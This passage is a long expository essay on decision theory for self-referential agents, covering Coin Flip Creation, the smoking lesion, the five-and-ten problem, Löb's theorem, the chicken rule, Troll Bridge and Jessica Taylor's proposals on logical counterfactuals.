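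Heighn's argument works well against the claim that EDT wins the million. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the problem, since Omega's program may still compare two options and return one, and someone could ask whether it compared them correctly. The argument also applies to the smoking lesion if the lesion wrote a smoker's program as completely as the coin wrote this agent's. Neither her cancer nor an abstainer's good health would then be due to a decision theory, so the lesion could not be used to refute EDT, just as the coin cannot be used to defend it.

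The argument doesn't extend to lesions that only partly determine the agent's decision procedure. Another critic of Treutlein objected that he was using a case about a perfect predictor to tell patients to choose treatments based on confounded correlations. A doctor who persuades a patient to change her behaviour breaks the link between the patient's genes and her behaviour, whereas Omega's guarantee rules out such a break.

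### When Omega also runs the program

In Treutlein's second version, Omega flips the coin and builds the agent as before, but then simulates the agent's decision and fills the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. The coin now affects the money only through the agent's program. Treutlein thought that UDT would probably one-box here even if it two-boxed in the original version, and he found this curious because the correlation between choices and payoffs is the same in both versions.

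The two versions differ only in what would happen if an agent did something it never does:

| Coin and choice | Original version | With the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tails, two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Heads, two-box (never happens) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Tails, one-box (never happens) | $0 | $1,000,000 |

No one could tell from past results which version Omega is using. But suppose a programmer made a tails agent one-box before Omega ran any simulation. The agent would lose $1,000 in the original version and gain $999,000 in the version with the simulation. A binding promise to one-box differs from a binding promise never to smoke in the same way. This difference justifies a different UDT verdict in the two versions, even though the correlation is the same.

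Whether it is a good reason depends on why the agent should care about a change that nobody can make. A causal theorist can easily care about such a change, since she already asks what would happen if an act had been different while its causes stayed the same. An evidential theorist cares only about the first two rows of the table, which are identical. Heighn rejects the second version as well as the first, because the coin still determines the agent's decision procedure.

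The contrast also depends on how Omega built the agent in the original version, which Treutlein leaves open. If Omega wrote a program with the single instruction to return "two-box", it had no need to predict anything. If Omega wrote a complicated program and checked what the program would do, it had already worked out the agent's decision before choosing where to use the program. Omega would then learn nothing new from the later simulation, so Nesov's argument would apply in the original version too, and a selfish UDT agent would one-box in both.

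### From reading a sign to running a simulation

MacAskill raises a similar difficulty for FDT, arguing that it draws a sharp line where none exists. Suppose a physical process, such as a lesion, tends to make people one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT treats the correlation as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process affects the money through another person, who examines the process and fills the box if they see that it will make the agent one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds this distinction arbitrary, since the person might barely understand what they are doing. One could also make the process itself gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation.

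Several people replied that every decision theory has sudden switches. Demski noted that an agent maximising expected utility will abandon an option worth 0.999 for one worth 1. The commenter Vaniver gave the example of two hotels, where the price of the dearer one changes by tiny steps until you suddenly switch to it from the cheaper one. Another commenter imagined being unsure whether you face a lesion or a predictor. If p is the probability of a lesion, and the predictor would be perfect, one-boxing is better by

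(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so the best choice switches at p = 0.999. The options are equally good at that point, so choosing wrongly near it costs almost nothing.

These replies explain why a choice can jump while the values behind it change smoothly. MacAskill's objection is stronger if the values jump too, which would happen if every predictor had to count as either running the agent's algorithm or being unrelated to it. FDT doesn't require that all-or-nothing classification. Let g be the probability that the box is full if the agent's program returns "one-box", and r the probability that it is full if the program returns "two-box". One-boxing is better whenever g − r is above 0.001. As a predictor's method improves from reading a crude sign to running a full simulation, g − r could rise gradually from 0 to 1.

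Demski's answer to a related objection shows what an intermediate case might be like. MacAskill had supposed that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, so a predictor can do better than chance by asking where you come from. Such a predictor runs nothing like your algorithm, and MacAskill thinks most real predictors would be similar. If so, FDT would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be its main attraction. Demski replied that the regularity may have a cause. Perhaps you and 10% of Scots read the same fairy tale as children, and it influenced how you all approach the problem. Supposing that you choose differently might then mean supposing that they do too, which could change what the predictor believes about Scots, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. Demski also doubted that one-boxing is right when the predictor's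 methods are very weak.

Vaniver disputed MacAskill's starting point, arguing that the simplest graph for the example puts the physical process upstream of the agent's decision, so FDT two-boxes whether or not somebody looks at the process. Another reader had never understood UDT to have a special rule for predictors who are agents. Both are right that the presence of a person doesn't matter in itself, but MacAskill doesn't say how this person can tell that the process will make the agent one-box. The agent's output affects what they find if they work out what the agent's program will do, but not if they look up the answer in a table of past cases. They can work it out without running a simulation, and a commenter on Oesterheld's post cites Stuart Armstrong for the point that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates you or predicts you in some other way.

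Coin Flip Creation provides a harder version of MacAskill's series. Omega could fill the box by looking at the coin again, by reading a label it had attached to the program, by checking for a line of code that only its one-boxers contain, or by running the program. The correlation is perfect in all four cases, and EDT always recommends one-boxing. For a UDT agent that holds the coin fixed, g − r is 0 when Omega looks at the coin and 1 when it runs the program. The line of code falls between these cases. There, the agent has to decide whether the line would still be there if the program returned something else, and it could not learn this by observing more cases.

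MacAskill doubts that such questions have answers, because he doesn't think there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different algorithms if it means the same. One commenter replied that this hardly matters, since a predictor that outputs "une boîte" when you output "one-box" is still tracking your choice, whatever you call its algorithm. That reply covers outputs that differ only in their labels, but it doesn't explain what else would be different if a program returned something it does not return. Demski agreed that this is a serious problem for FDT. He thought CDT and EDT would eventually face it too, since an agent that is a computer program may be able to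 prove what it will do.

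## Reasoning about an output the program will not give

A UDT agent holds its source code S fixed and compares the outputs S might return. But a deterministic program returns only one output on a given input. If S returns "smoke", supposing that it returns "abstain" contradicts the text of S, just as "7 × 8 = 54" contradicts arithmetic. To compare two outputs, the agent has to work out what would follow from each, even though at least one of them is impossible.

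Ordinary logic is little help here, because anything follows from a contradiction. Logicians usually count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. So if the agent will smoke, "if it abstains, it will live forever" and "if it abstains, it will die tonight" are both true. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a LessWrong post, gives the example that in a deterministic universe, it is true that a different choice would have made Santa appear. If the universe is also computable, such silly conditionals have proofs.

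Most philosophical accounts of counterfactuals concern situations that could have occurred. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent reasoning about its own code sometimes needs "counterlogicals", which are counterfactuals about impossible situations. Functional decision theory (FDT) also needs them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, without explaining how to calculate probabilities under that supposition. He adds that it isn't obvious why they model the supposition as a mathematical falsehood.

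The difficulty is easy to miss from outside, because someone who writes down a decision problem leaves a gap for the agent and can try different programs in it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that making this gap takes most of the work, and that an agent inside the problem has to do without it. People seem to manage this. If you know that you will take $10 over $5, you may think you would take the $5 only if you were blind, but you can still see that taking it would be worse.

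### Choosing by proof

Proof-based versions of UDT replace Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition" with a search for proofs. The agent has the source code of the world-program and of itself. It also has a formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA is strong enough to describe programs and proofs, since one can encode both as numbers. In its simplest form, the algorithm has two steps:

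1. For each possible output a, search for a proof of a statement of the form "if S returns a, the payoff is u".
2. Return the output with the highest u.

The agent only has to prove conditionals, not picture an impossible world, and some conditionals have proofs that don't depend on what it will do. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent can read the world-program and prove, without examining its own code, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it takes one box. In the lesion program given earlier, with the payoff averaged over who has the lesion, the same kind of proof gives −10 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, so it smokes.

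Other proofs may exist too, which is a problem because a proof that S does not return a also proves every conditional that begins "if S returns a", whatever payoff follows.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proof-searching agent that takes the $5. In slightly simplified notation, the two programs are:

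```
def world():
    return S()

def S():
    search, up to some limit, for a proof of
        "if S() = 5 then world() = x, and if S() = 10 then world() = y"
        where x is greater than y
    if the search succeeds: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The $10 bill is the default, and the agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that $5 is better. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find such a proof because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

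By Löb's theorem, a formal system such as PA can prove "if Q is provable, then Q" only when it can already prove Q. The system therefore doesn't allow the step from "there is a proof of Q" to "Q is true" for every statement Q, even though the point of a proof is to establish that something is true. The theorem also means that one can show Q is provable by proving "if Q is provable, then Q" in the system.

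The usual proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, as the outline in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) explains for the case where Q is a statement about two programs cooperating. For any Q, it goes roughly like this:

1. Construct a sentence R that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then Q". A standard theorem of logic guarantees that one can.
2. Suppose R is provable. Then PA can also prove that R is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining that fact with R gives a proof of Q.
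3. By assumption, if Q is provable, then Q is true. So if R is provable, then Q.
4. The last line is exactly what R asserts, so it amounts to a proof of R.
5. Since R is provable, Q follows.

When Q is a contradiction, the statement "if Q is provable, then Q" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this claim only if it can prove the contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

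In the five-and-ten problem, let Q be the statement "if S takes the $5 it gets $5, and if S takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument is then:

1. Suppose Q is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of Q is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a conditional with a false first part is always true.
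5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and everything it believes is true. The conditional about the $10 is true because the agent takes the $5, which it does because it has proved the conditional. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and note that more thought does not correct the mistake.

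*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* traces the error to the agent's rule, which amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I'll take the $5". A proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it. The post illustrates this with an agent that would like a coffee but follows the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I'll kill myself", which, by Löb's theorem, leads it to kill itself.

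Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since their agent ignores any proof that favours the $10. A fairer agent would search the shortest proofs first and act on the first complete comparison it found. It would take the $10 here because the honest proof is very short, but this depends on how simple the world is. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) considers a world-program that runs a long, complicated calculation before it pays out for the better act. An honest proof has to include this calculation, but a spurious proof may be shorter because it only has to show that the agent won't choose that act.

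The same post describes a more alarming case, in which a separate program supplies the agent with proofs and the agent checks each one before acting on it. The supplier looks only for proofs that favour the worse act. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the proof is valid, so it passes the agent's check. Nesov remarked in the comments that such a supplier could make the agent do anything. So even if its mathematical reasoning is free of mistakes, a UDT agent also needs some way to exclude conditionals that are true only because of what it is about to do.

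### Acting against a proof

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes a repair that its author developed with Nesov. They give the agent an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof in the formal system, so that no limit on the search is needed. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If there is a proof that S does not return some output a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each output a, find a payoff u for which there is a proof of "if S returns a, the payoff is u". If some output has no such payoff, give up.
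3. Return the output with the highest payoff.

The first step is now called the chicken rule, because the post describes it as playing chicken with the universe. If there is a proof that the agent will not do something, the agent does it. If the formal system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, and the agent never acts on the rule.

Suppose there were a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0. The world-program also yields a proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and the two together prove that the agent does not take the $10. By the first step, the agent would then take it, so the system would have proved something false. The rule therefore ensures that the spurious proof does not exist if the system is sound. The post uses the same argument for Newcomb's problem, where a proof that one-boxing pays $42, combined with the proof that it pays $1,000,000, would prove that the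 agent does not one-box.

Under the repair, the agent can coherently suppose an output that it won't give. The supposition is false, but the agent's formal system cannot disprove it, so absurd consequences don't follow. Nesov pointed out that each possible output then has its own consistent theory of what would happen. The repair also gives "optimal" a precise meaning for a deterministic agent, since the agent always returns the output that the formal system proves best, if there is one.

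This construction doesn't cover everything UDT was meant to cover. No real computer has the oracle, and the agent gives up if the payoff of some output has no proof, as often happens in games where the players are not alike. Nesov also came to think it less interesting than he had hoped, because one could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the formal system cannot analyze. But that would require finding every copy of the agent in the world, and anyone who could do so would already have solved the problem of what depends on the agent's choice.

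The agent also cannot verify that the repair works, because the argument assumes that the formal system is sound, and the system cannot prove its own soundness. The next problem relies on this limitation.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski presents the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits all the results in the post to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent gets +10 for crossing safely, −10 if it is blown up, and 0 for not crossing.

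The agent looks for a provable payoff for each act and takes the act with the highest one. It therefore never crosses unless it has proved that crossing pays at least 0. According to Demski, agents of this kind avoid the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. Here the agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then it must have proved that crossing pays +10 or 0.
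3. It has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, which together imply that it does not cross. But since it does cross, PA can also prove that it does, by following the program step by step. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing pays −10.

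The agent can prove that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it stays off. The chicken rule does not help, because the agent has no proof that contradicts the bad one. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent could read the true payoff of the $10 from the world-program. Here, it can derive from the troll's program only that crossing yields +10 if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

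Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He accepts its decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proof can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety it cannot prove. But the agent ought to be unsure what would happen, and it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. One reader objected that the result depends on what the agent does by default when it finds no proof. Demski replied that one can change the troll to suit a different agent, and that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on its default.

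### The likeness to the smoking lesion

Demski makes the comparison with the smoking lesion himself, in a section of the post devoted to it. He has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original is set up. He matches the two problems point by point:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible fault inside the agent | The lesion | Inconsistent logic |
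| Act that the fault favours | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault leads to | Cancer | The explosion |
| What stops the agent | A correlation between smoking and cancer | A proof that crossing leads to disaster |

In both cases, the agent rejects an act because performing it would be evidence of something wrong with the process that chose it. Demski attributes this to the way both EDT agents and proof-based agents evaluate an act. They add it to what they already know, as if they had observed it, and then work out what else would be true.

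Troll Bridge is harder to dismiss than the smoking lesion because the two usual replies to the lesion problem fail here. One reply is that a self-aware agent already has the bad news. The Troll Bridge agent has read all its source code, but the code does not reveal whether PA is consistent, and if PA is consistent, no proof in PA could settle the question. The other reply is that the study describes people who decide differently. In Troll Bridge, the link between crossing and disaster comes from the agent's own program, so the agent cannot attribute it to an unsuitable reference class.

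Dai's formula for UDT disregards the lesion when the lesion is part of the world's starting data, but it doesn't specify how to work out an output's consequences. An agent that works them out by proof can treat its own output as a symptom even when no gene or survey is involved.

### Whether the agent is reasoning badly

Some readers of Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should stay off it.

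Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by exposing her queen. But she reasons that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she decides against it. Demski thought she should have considered the move's consequences before judging it by what it would reveal about her.

In the exchange that followed, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of more foolish moves to come. But he rejected the inference when the move looks foolish only because of the bad play expected after it. He also allowed that the proof-based agent might be sane by this standard, since it requires proof and can't prove that crossing is safe.

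To strengthen his case, he gave a version for an agent that can take risks. This agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic can refute. If it assigns probability zero to either crossing or not crossing, it takes that act. This is the chicken rule again, and it ensures that EDT never has to divide by zero. Otherwise the agent follows EDT, taking the act with the higher expected utility and staying off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was zero.

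Suppose the agent crosses even though there is a proof that crossing yields −10. Staying off yields 0, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule and not because of expected utility. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays off the bridge.

The size of the loss makes no difference to Demski's agent. If being blown up meant a loss of only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that it was faulty. Demski's agent would still stay off the bridge, because it is certain that it would be blown up. This seems to me a mistake, since the agent's only evidence of a fault is an argument that starts by assuming there is a proof that crossing leads to disaster.

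Another commenter suggested that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is broken and expect an explosion, but that the agent's mistake might be to use this inference when deciding whether to cross. The agent's logic controls its act, and not the other way round. This is the causal theorist's complaint about EDT, with a fact of mathematics in place of the lesion. A different reader defended the agent. If its code implies that it won't cross and it then crosses, PA is inconsistent, so in that sense the agent controls whether PA is consistent. Demski did not find this absurd in itself, but noted that the agent expects the explosion only because it expects the explosion, and that agents who think this way do badly.

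### Uncertainty in place of proof

An obvious response is to make the agent uncertain about mathematics. One commenter proposed an agent that is 99% confident that crossing yields +10. Its expected utility would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it would cross, and not for a dumb reason. Demski replied that if this agent still becomes certain of whatever it sees proved, it will become certain that crossing leads to the explosion when it finds the argument from Löb's theorem.

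Demski claims that the same happens with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. An agent using it might cross the bridge safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. The post omits the derivation. One reply proposed changing the agent so that it would disbelieve any proof of the explosion. The step from "there is a proof" to "it is true" then fails, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the proof never appears.

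Uncertainty about hardware doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad results. The agent can now calculate an expected utility for going right, since the act has a positive probability, but that figure assumes it is insane. An agent that always goes left for this reason is making a mistake.

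An agent could instead learn about each act by occasionally trying it at random. On Troll Bridge, the troll can count random exploration as a dumb reason for crossing, and Demski shows that the argument from Löb's theorem then applies again. Exploration can also mislead an agent in less artificial problems. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A rare random theft might have no bad consequences for her, because the interviewer can't predict it or treats it as an anomaly, but she wouldn't get the job if stealing were her policy. The results of the random theft would therefore mislead her about whether to adopt that policy.

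Another commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding the bad proof. Demski replied that this assumed a solution to another hard problem, how to make an agent reason only as far as reasoning helps it. The bad proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before its other conclusions were reliable.

Demski describes this as a catch-22. Agents without the chicken rule are misled by the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls, but agents with the rule fail Troll Bridge. One could accept this and treat Troll Bridge as too hard, but he also considers dropping the assumption that an agent's expectations about an act must follow from what it can prove about the act.

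### Conditional probability as a basic notion

EDT calculates the probability of B given A as P(A and B) / P(A), which is undefined if P(A) is zero. The conditional probability can still seem clear in such cases. For example, a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing on the exact centre of a board, but given that it lands there, it has certainly hit the board. The philosopher Alan Hájek is known for arguing that, for this reason, conditional probability is the basic notion and is not defined by the ratio.

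In a comment on Jessica Taylor's proposals for replacing logical counterfactuals, Demski claimed that an agent much like an EDT agent could use this idea to avoid both problems. The idea helps with the five-and-ten problem because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 can still have a definite expectation about taking the $10, and that expectation can be $10. The agent no longer needs the chicken rule to keep the probability of taking the $10 above zero.

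Troll Bridge requires a more radical change. The agent in Demski's probabilistic version gives crossing a positive probability, so the ratio is defined, and a proof that crossing leads to disaster sets the probability of disaster given crossing to 1. Filling in the cases where the ratio is undefined would not change this. The usual theories that treat conditional probability as basic keep the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), so they agree with the ratio whenever P(A) is positive. To cross the bridge, the agent has to expect something different from what it could prove about crossing, even though it considers crossing possible.

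Demski defends this in the comments on *Troll Bridge*. He wants an agent to learn its expectations from experience, and asks only that they be accurate when the agent actually performs the act. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges would expect to cross this one safely. A commenter worried that such an agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence and might do so elsewhere. Demski replied that any solution has to make this sacrifice, and that the agent would never actually encounter a proof of the explosion, so its expectations would conflict with proof only hypothetically.

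His case is persuasive for bridges the agent has crossed before. It is less helpful for an act the agent never performs, because experience cannot correct the agent's expectations about it. The outputs a UDT agent rejects are usually acts of this kind.

### Formal work since 2024

Formal work on self-referential agents has continued, mostly on related questions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, because their usual assumptions imply Löb's theorem. It proposes two logics that avoid this. They cover what an agent may conclude about its own beliefs, but not what it should suppose about an act it won't perform.

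*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent will preserve its own properties over time. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, and the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT. Reasoning with probabilities helps less in the troll bridge problem, where such an agent still refuses to cross.

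Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) considers programs that can read each other's code and base their choices on proofs about each other. If two copies of a program each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, the same circular reasoning as in the five-and-ten problem leads both to cooperate. The paper presents provability as "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning".

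*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends this work on programs with a limited search. Earlier proofs of a bounded version of Löb's theorem assumed that a system can verify its own proofs very efficiently. The paper proves a weaker bound that can replace this assumption, and shows that two copies of such a program still cooperate if their search limit is high enough. This strengthens the foundations of proof-based agents, but it also means one can't blame spurious proofs on the unrealistic assumption of unlimited search.

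*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to addressing the problem of untaken acts. Its agents consider many hypotheses about the universe, each describing the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings, and they update on their own acts as on any other evidence. This is a form of EDT, so an act with zero probability would make the agent divide by zero. The paper therefore assumes a "grain of uncertainty", in which every possible history has a positive probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random guarantees this. The paper sets FDT aside, in part because it is hard to formalise in this setting.

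The assumption ensures that the agent's expectations exist, but not that they are sensible. Suppose an agent facing the two bills gives a probability of 0.99 to a universe in which it always takes the $5 and gets $5, and 0.01 to a random universe in which it takes either bill with equal probability and gets $3 on average. It can take the $10 only in the random universe, so it expects $3 if it takes the $10 and about $4.99 if it takes the $5. It takes the $5, and the result makes it more confident in the first universe. A richer set of hypotheses would include a universe in which the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, but the grain of uncertainty alone doesn't give that universe enough weight to change the agent's choice.

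## Whether a different choice implies a different program

In 2020, the researcher Jessica Taylor argued that decision theorists should give up logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and later simulates A and confirms that it outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken another action, Y, and wants to say the feeling was right. But if the robot had taken Y, A would have output Y, and the simulation showed that A outputs X.

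Nobody has given a good account of such an incoherent world, and Taylor suspects nobody could, since anyone who reasons about it for long enough will run into the contradiction. She accepts that the robot's question still needs an answer and offers two, "counterfactual nonrealism" and "policy-dependent source code".

In the discussion, Demski raised the example of an agent that keeps coming to a fork where the left path has always paid $10 and the right path pays $5. The agent's program, A, goes left. The two proposals differ over what the agent is thinking about when it considers going right.

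### No fact about the other path

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what the agent would have found on the right. There are only the acts it performs and the observations it receives. But before it chooses, it doesn't know which act it will perform, so it can ask what follows if it goes left and if it goes right. It finds that left guarantees $10 and right guarantees $5, so it goes left. Taylor says proof-based versions of UDT basically work this way.

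These conditionals stop being useful once the agent has worked out that A goes left, because any conditional that begins "if I go right" is then trivially true. An observer with a faster computer may work this out before the agent has moved. Taylor sees this as a serious problem, because agents who know different amounts will judge the same conditionals differently, so one agent can hardly say whether another chose well. For example, the observer cannot praise the agent for avoiding a path that would have led to a worse outcome.

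Counterfactual nonrealism must also handle the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, and Taylor concedes that the usual remedy, the chicken rule, has problems with Troll Bridge. She thinks nonrealism leads most naturally to timeless decision theory, under which an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

Demski questioned whether a nonrealist can describe an agent as a function S from observations to acts, as UDT does. If a coin lands heads, S("tails") still has a definite value, which looks like a fact about what the agent would have done. Taylor replied that this value is a logical fact, not a logical counterfactual. She seems to be right, since anyone can run a program on an input it never received. The contradiction arises only from supposing that the same program gives a different output for the same input.

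Taylor later built a formal model of nonrealism in linear logic, where using a premise can use it up, much as buying a candy bar uses up a dollar. In her model of the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, the agent has one "start" premise and can use it to take either bill. It can construct a plan for each bill in advance, but it can't derive both outcomes together. It can infer what its program returns only after acting, so it can't first deduce that it will take the $5 and then conclude that the $10 is worthless.

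One commenter thought the model offered little that other approaches didn't, and worried that logical correlations would be hard to represent with premises that can be used only once. In Newcomb's problem, the program's output has to be used twice, in the forecast and in the choice. The commenter acknowledged that Taylor avoids this problem by treating facts about the program's output as ordinary facts, which the agent can use any number of times.

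### Different code on the other path

Taylor's other proposal starts from the difference between a policy and a program. Many programs can carry out the same policy, but each program carries out only one. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, and it would not have found that its code was A. The proposal therefore doesn't require a world in which a program returns something other than what it actually returns.

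On this view, what an agent finds when it reads its code depends on its whole policy, including acts it hasn't performed yet. Suppose program A goes left after reading that its code is A. An agent whose policy is to go right after reading this can't have code A. It will read something else, perhaps B, and follow its policy for that case. Taylor compares learning that one's code is A to learning that Omega predicts one will do whatever A does. She thinks UDT is the natural decision theory here because the agent has to compare whole policies.

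The proposal also blocks spurious proofs. A proof that A goes left no longer makes every claim about going right true, because an agent that went right would not be running A. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary. Troll Bridge might still be a problem, depending on how one chooses the alternative code.

An agent considering the right path at the fork imagines having code that goes right even after a long run of $10 payments on the left. Demski asked what sort of universe would contain such an agent. Perhaps forks like this almost never occur there, and the right path is very unlikely to pay $5 and very likely to pay $100. If so, the agent will go right because it is reasoning about a universe quite unlike its own.

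Demski developed this into an example with a series of "exception-selves". The tenth, for instance, has a rule in its code to go right if, after at least ten turns, it has gone right at most a tenth of the time. Suppose the universes that produce such programs vary widely in their rewards, and 10% of them are much richer than the real one. Then one of the first ten or so exception-selves probably lives in a very rich universe. Whenever the real agent's share of left turns rises above about 90%, that exception-self is due to go right. Going left would prove that the agent is not that self, so it goes right and gets $5. Demski admitted that he was guessing how such an agent would reason, but he thought it might never learn to go left consistently.

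Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have an even stranger implication. Suppose an agent that thinks it values turning left considers turning right on the tenth turn. Turning right might best serve that goal after all, the agent might really have some other goal, or it might not maximise anything. Someone who holds the code fixed has to accept the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest of the three to imagine. This is a fair point about explaining the turn, but Demski's complaint was about choosing it. An agent can explain why it would turn right without learning anything about how good the outcome would be.

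### How the lesion comes back

Taylor added that the more odd exceptions an agent makes, the stronger the evidence that it came from a process that produces agents with complicated goals. She called this "pretty similar to the smoking lesion problem" and expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat what sort of agent you are as a consequence of your policy. She did not work out the lesion problem, and she agreed with Demski that its usual framing has its own complications.

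An agent that knows its code can smoke under EDT because the lesion has the same probability, q, whichever act it supposes. But that argument compares two acts by an agent with the same code. Under Taylor's proposal, supposing that the agent abstains means supposing that it has a program that abstains, so the probability of the lesion may depend on where such programs come from. If the lesion helps determine people's programs, and the study's rates apply to those programs, then with the numbers used throughout, the probability of the lesion is 0.69 for a program that smokes and 0.03 for one that abstains. Smoking scores −59 and abstaining −3, the same as for an EDT agent with no self-knowledge. Reading its code doesn't help the agent, because it would have read different code if it were going to abstain.

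The correlation doesn't always return. If the lesion works only by adding a taste for cigarettes, and programs with that taste are equally likely to abstain with or without the lesion, an agent can suppose that it abstains but keeps the same taste, which leaves q unchanged. But to do this, the agent needs to know how often each kind of program comes from each kind of history, which is the same sort of information an EDT agent would use.

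Demski thought that changing the code "seems to only push the rough spots further back", since the new code could contradict the process by which programmers wrote it. Taylor accepted that supposing different code means supposing a different past. An agent that finds its code is B instead of A should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that something earlier led them to do so. The chain would end in different initial conditions, random events, or laws of physics, or in a different location for the agent. This keeps the imagined world consistent, but it gives up the fixed history that allowed the agent to ignore the lesion.

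Demski also objected that if an updateless agent sets aside its observations and everything it has worked out about logic, there is no reason to trust its beliefs about which code goes with which policy, because finding that out takes reasoning and not just a good prior. Taylor answered that her agent would be updateless about observations but would keep what it had learned about logic. Demski said he both liked and hated treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. He liked it because nobody had managed to treat them alike without giving up updatelessness, but it still felt wrong to him.

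Taylor claimed that an account of different code had a better chance of success than an account of incoherent worlds, but she never said she had a finished theory. After she built the linear logic model, she moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism, though not confidently. One reason was that policy-dependent source code requires a collection of deterministic universes to contain the alternative programs.

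### The smallest change to the code

A commenter suggested a simpler version. In the world where you take Y, your code is A′, which is the same as A except that it returns Y in this situation. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's "twin network", which has two copies of a causal model, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. The copies share background factors, and only the second contains the change. The commenter and colleagues had published a paper that applies the method to models written as programs. Taylor agreed that this was a form of policy-dependent source code, one that changes the code as little as possible.

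At the fork, A′ goes left on every turn but this one. The universe is otherwise the same, so A′ gets $5 and the agent prefers to go left. In the lesion problem, A′ has the same taste for cigarettes and the same history as A, but abstains. The lesion is equally likely in both cases, so smoking scores 10 more than abstaining, and the agent smokes.

| What the agent supposes when it considers abstaining | Probability of the lesion, smoking and abstaining | Choice |
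|---|---|---|
| The same code returns "abstain" | q and q | Smoke |
| One line of the code is different, with the same history | q and q | Smoke |
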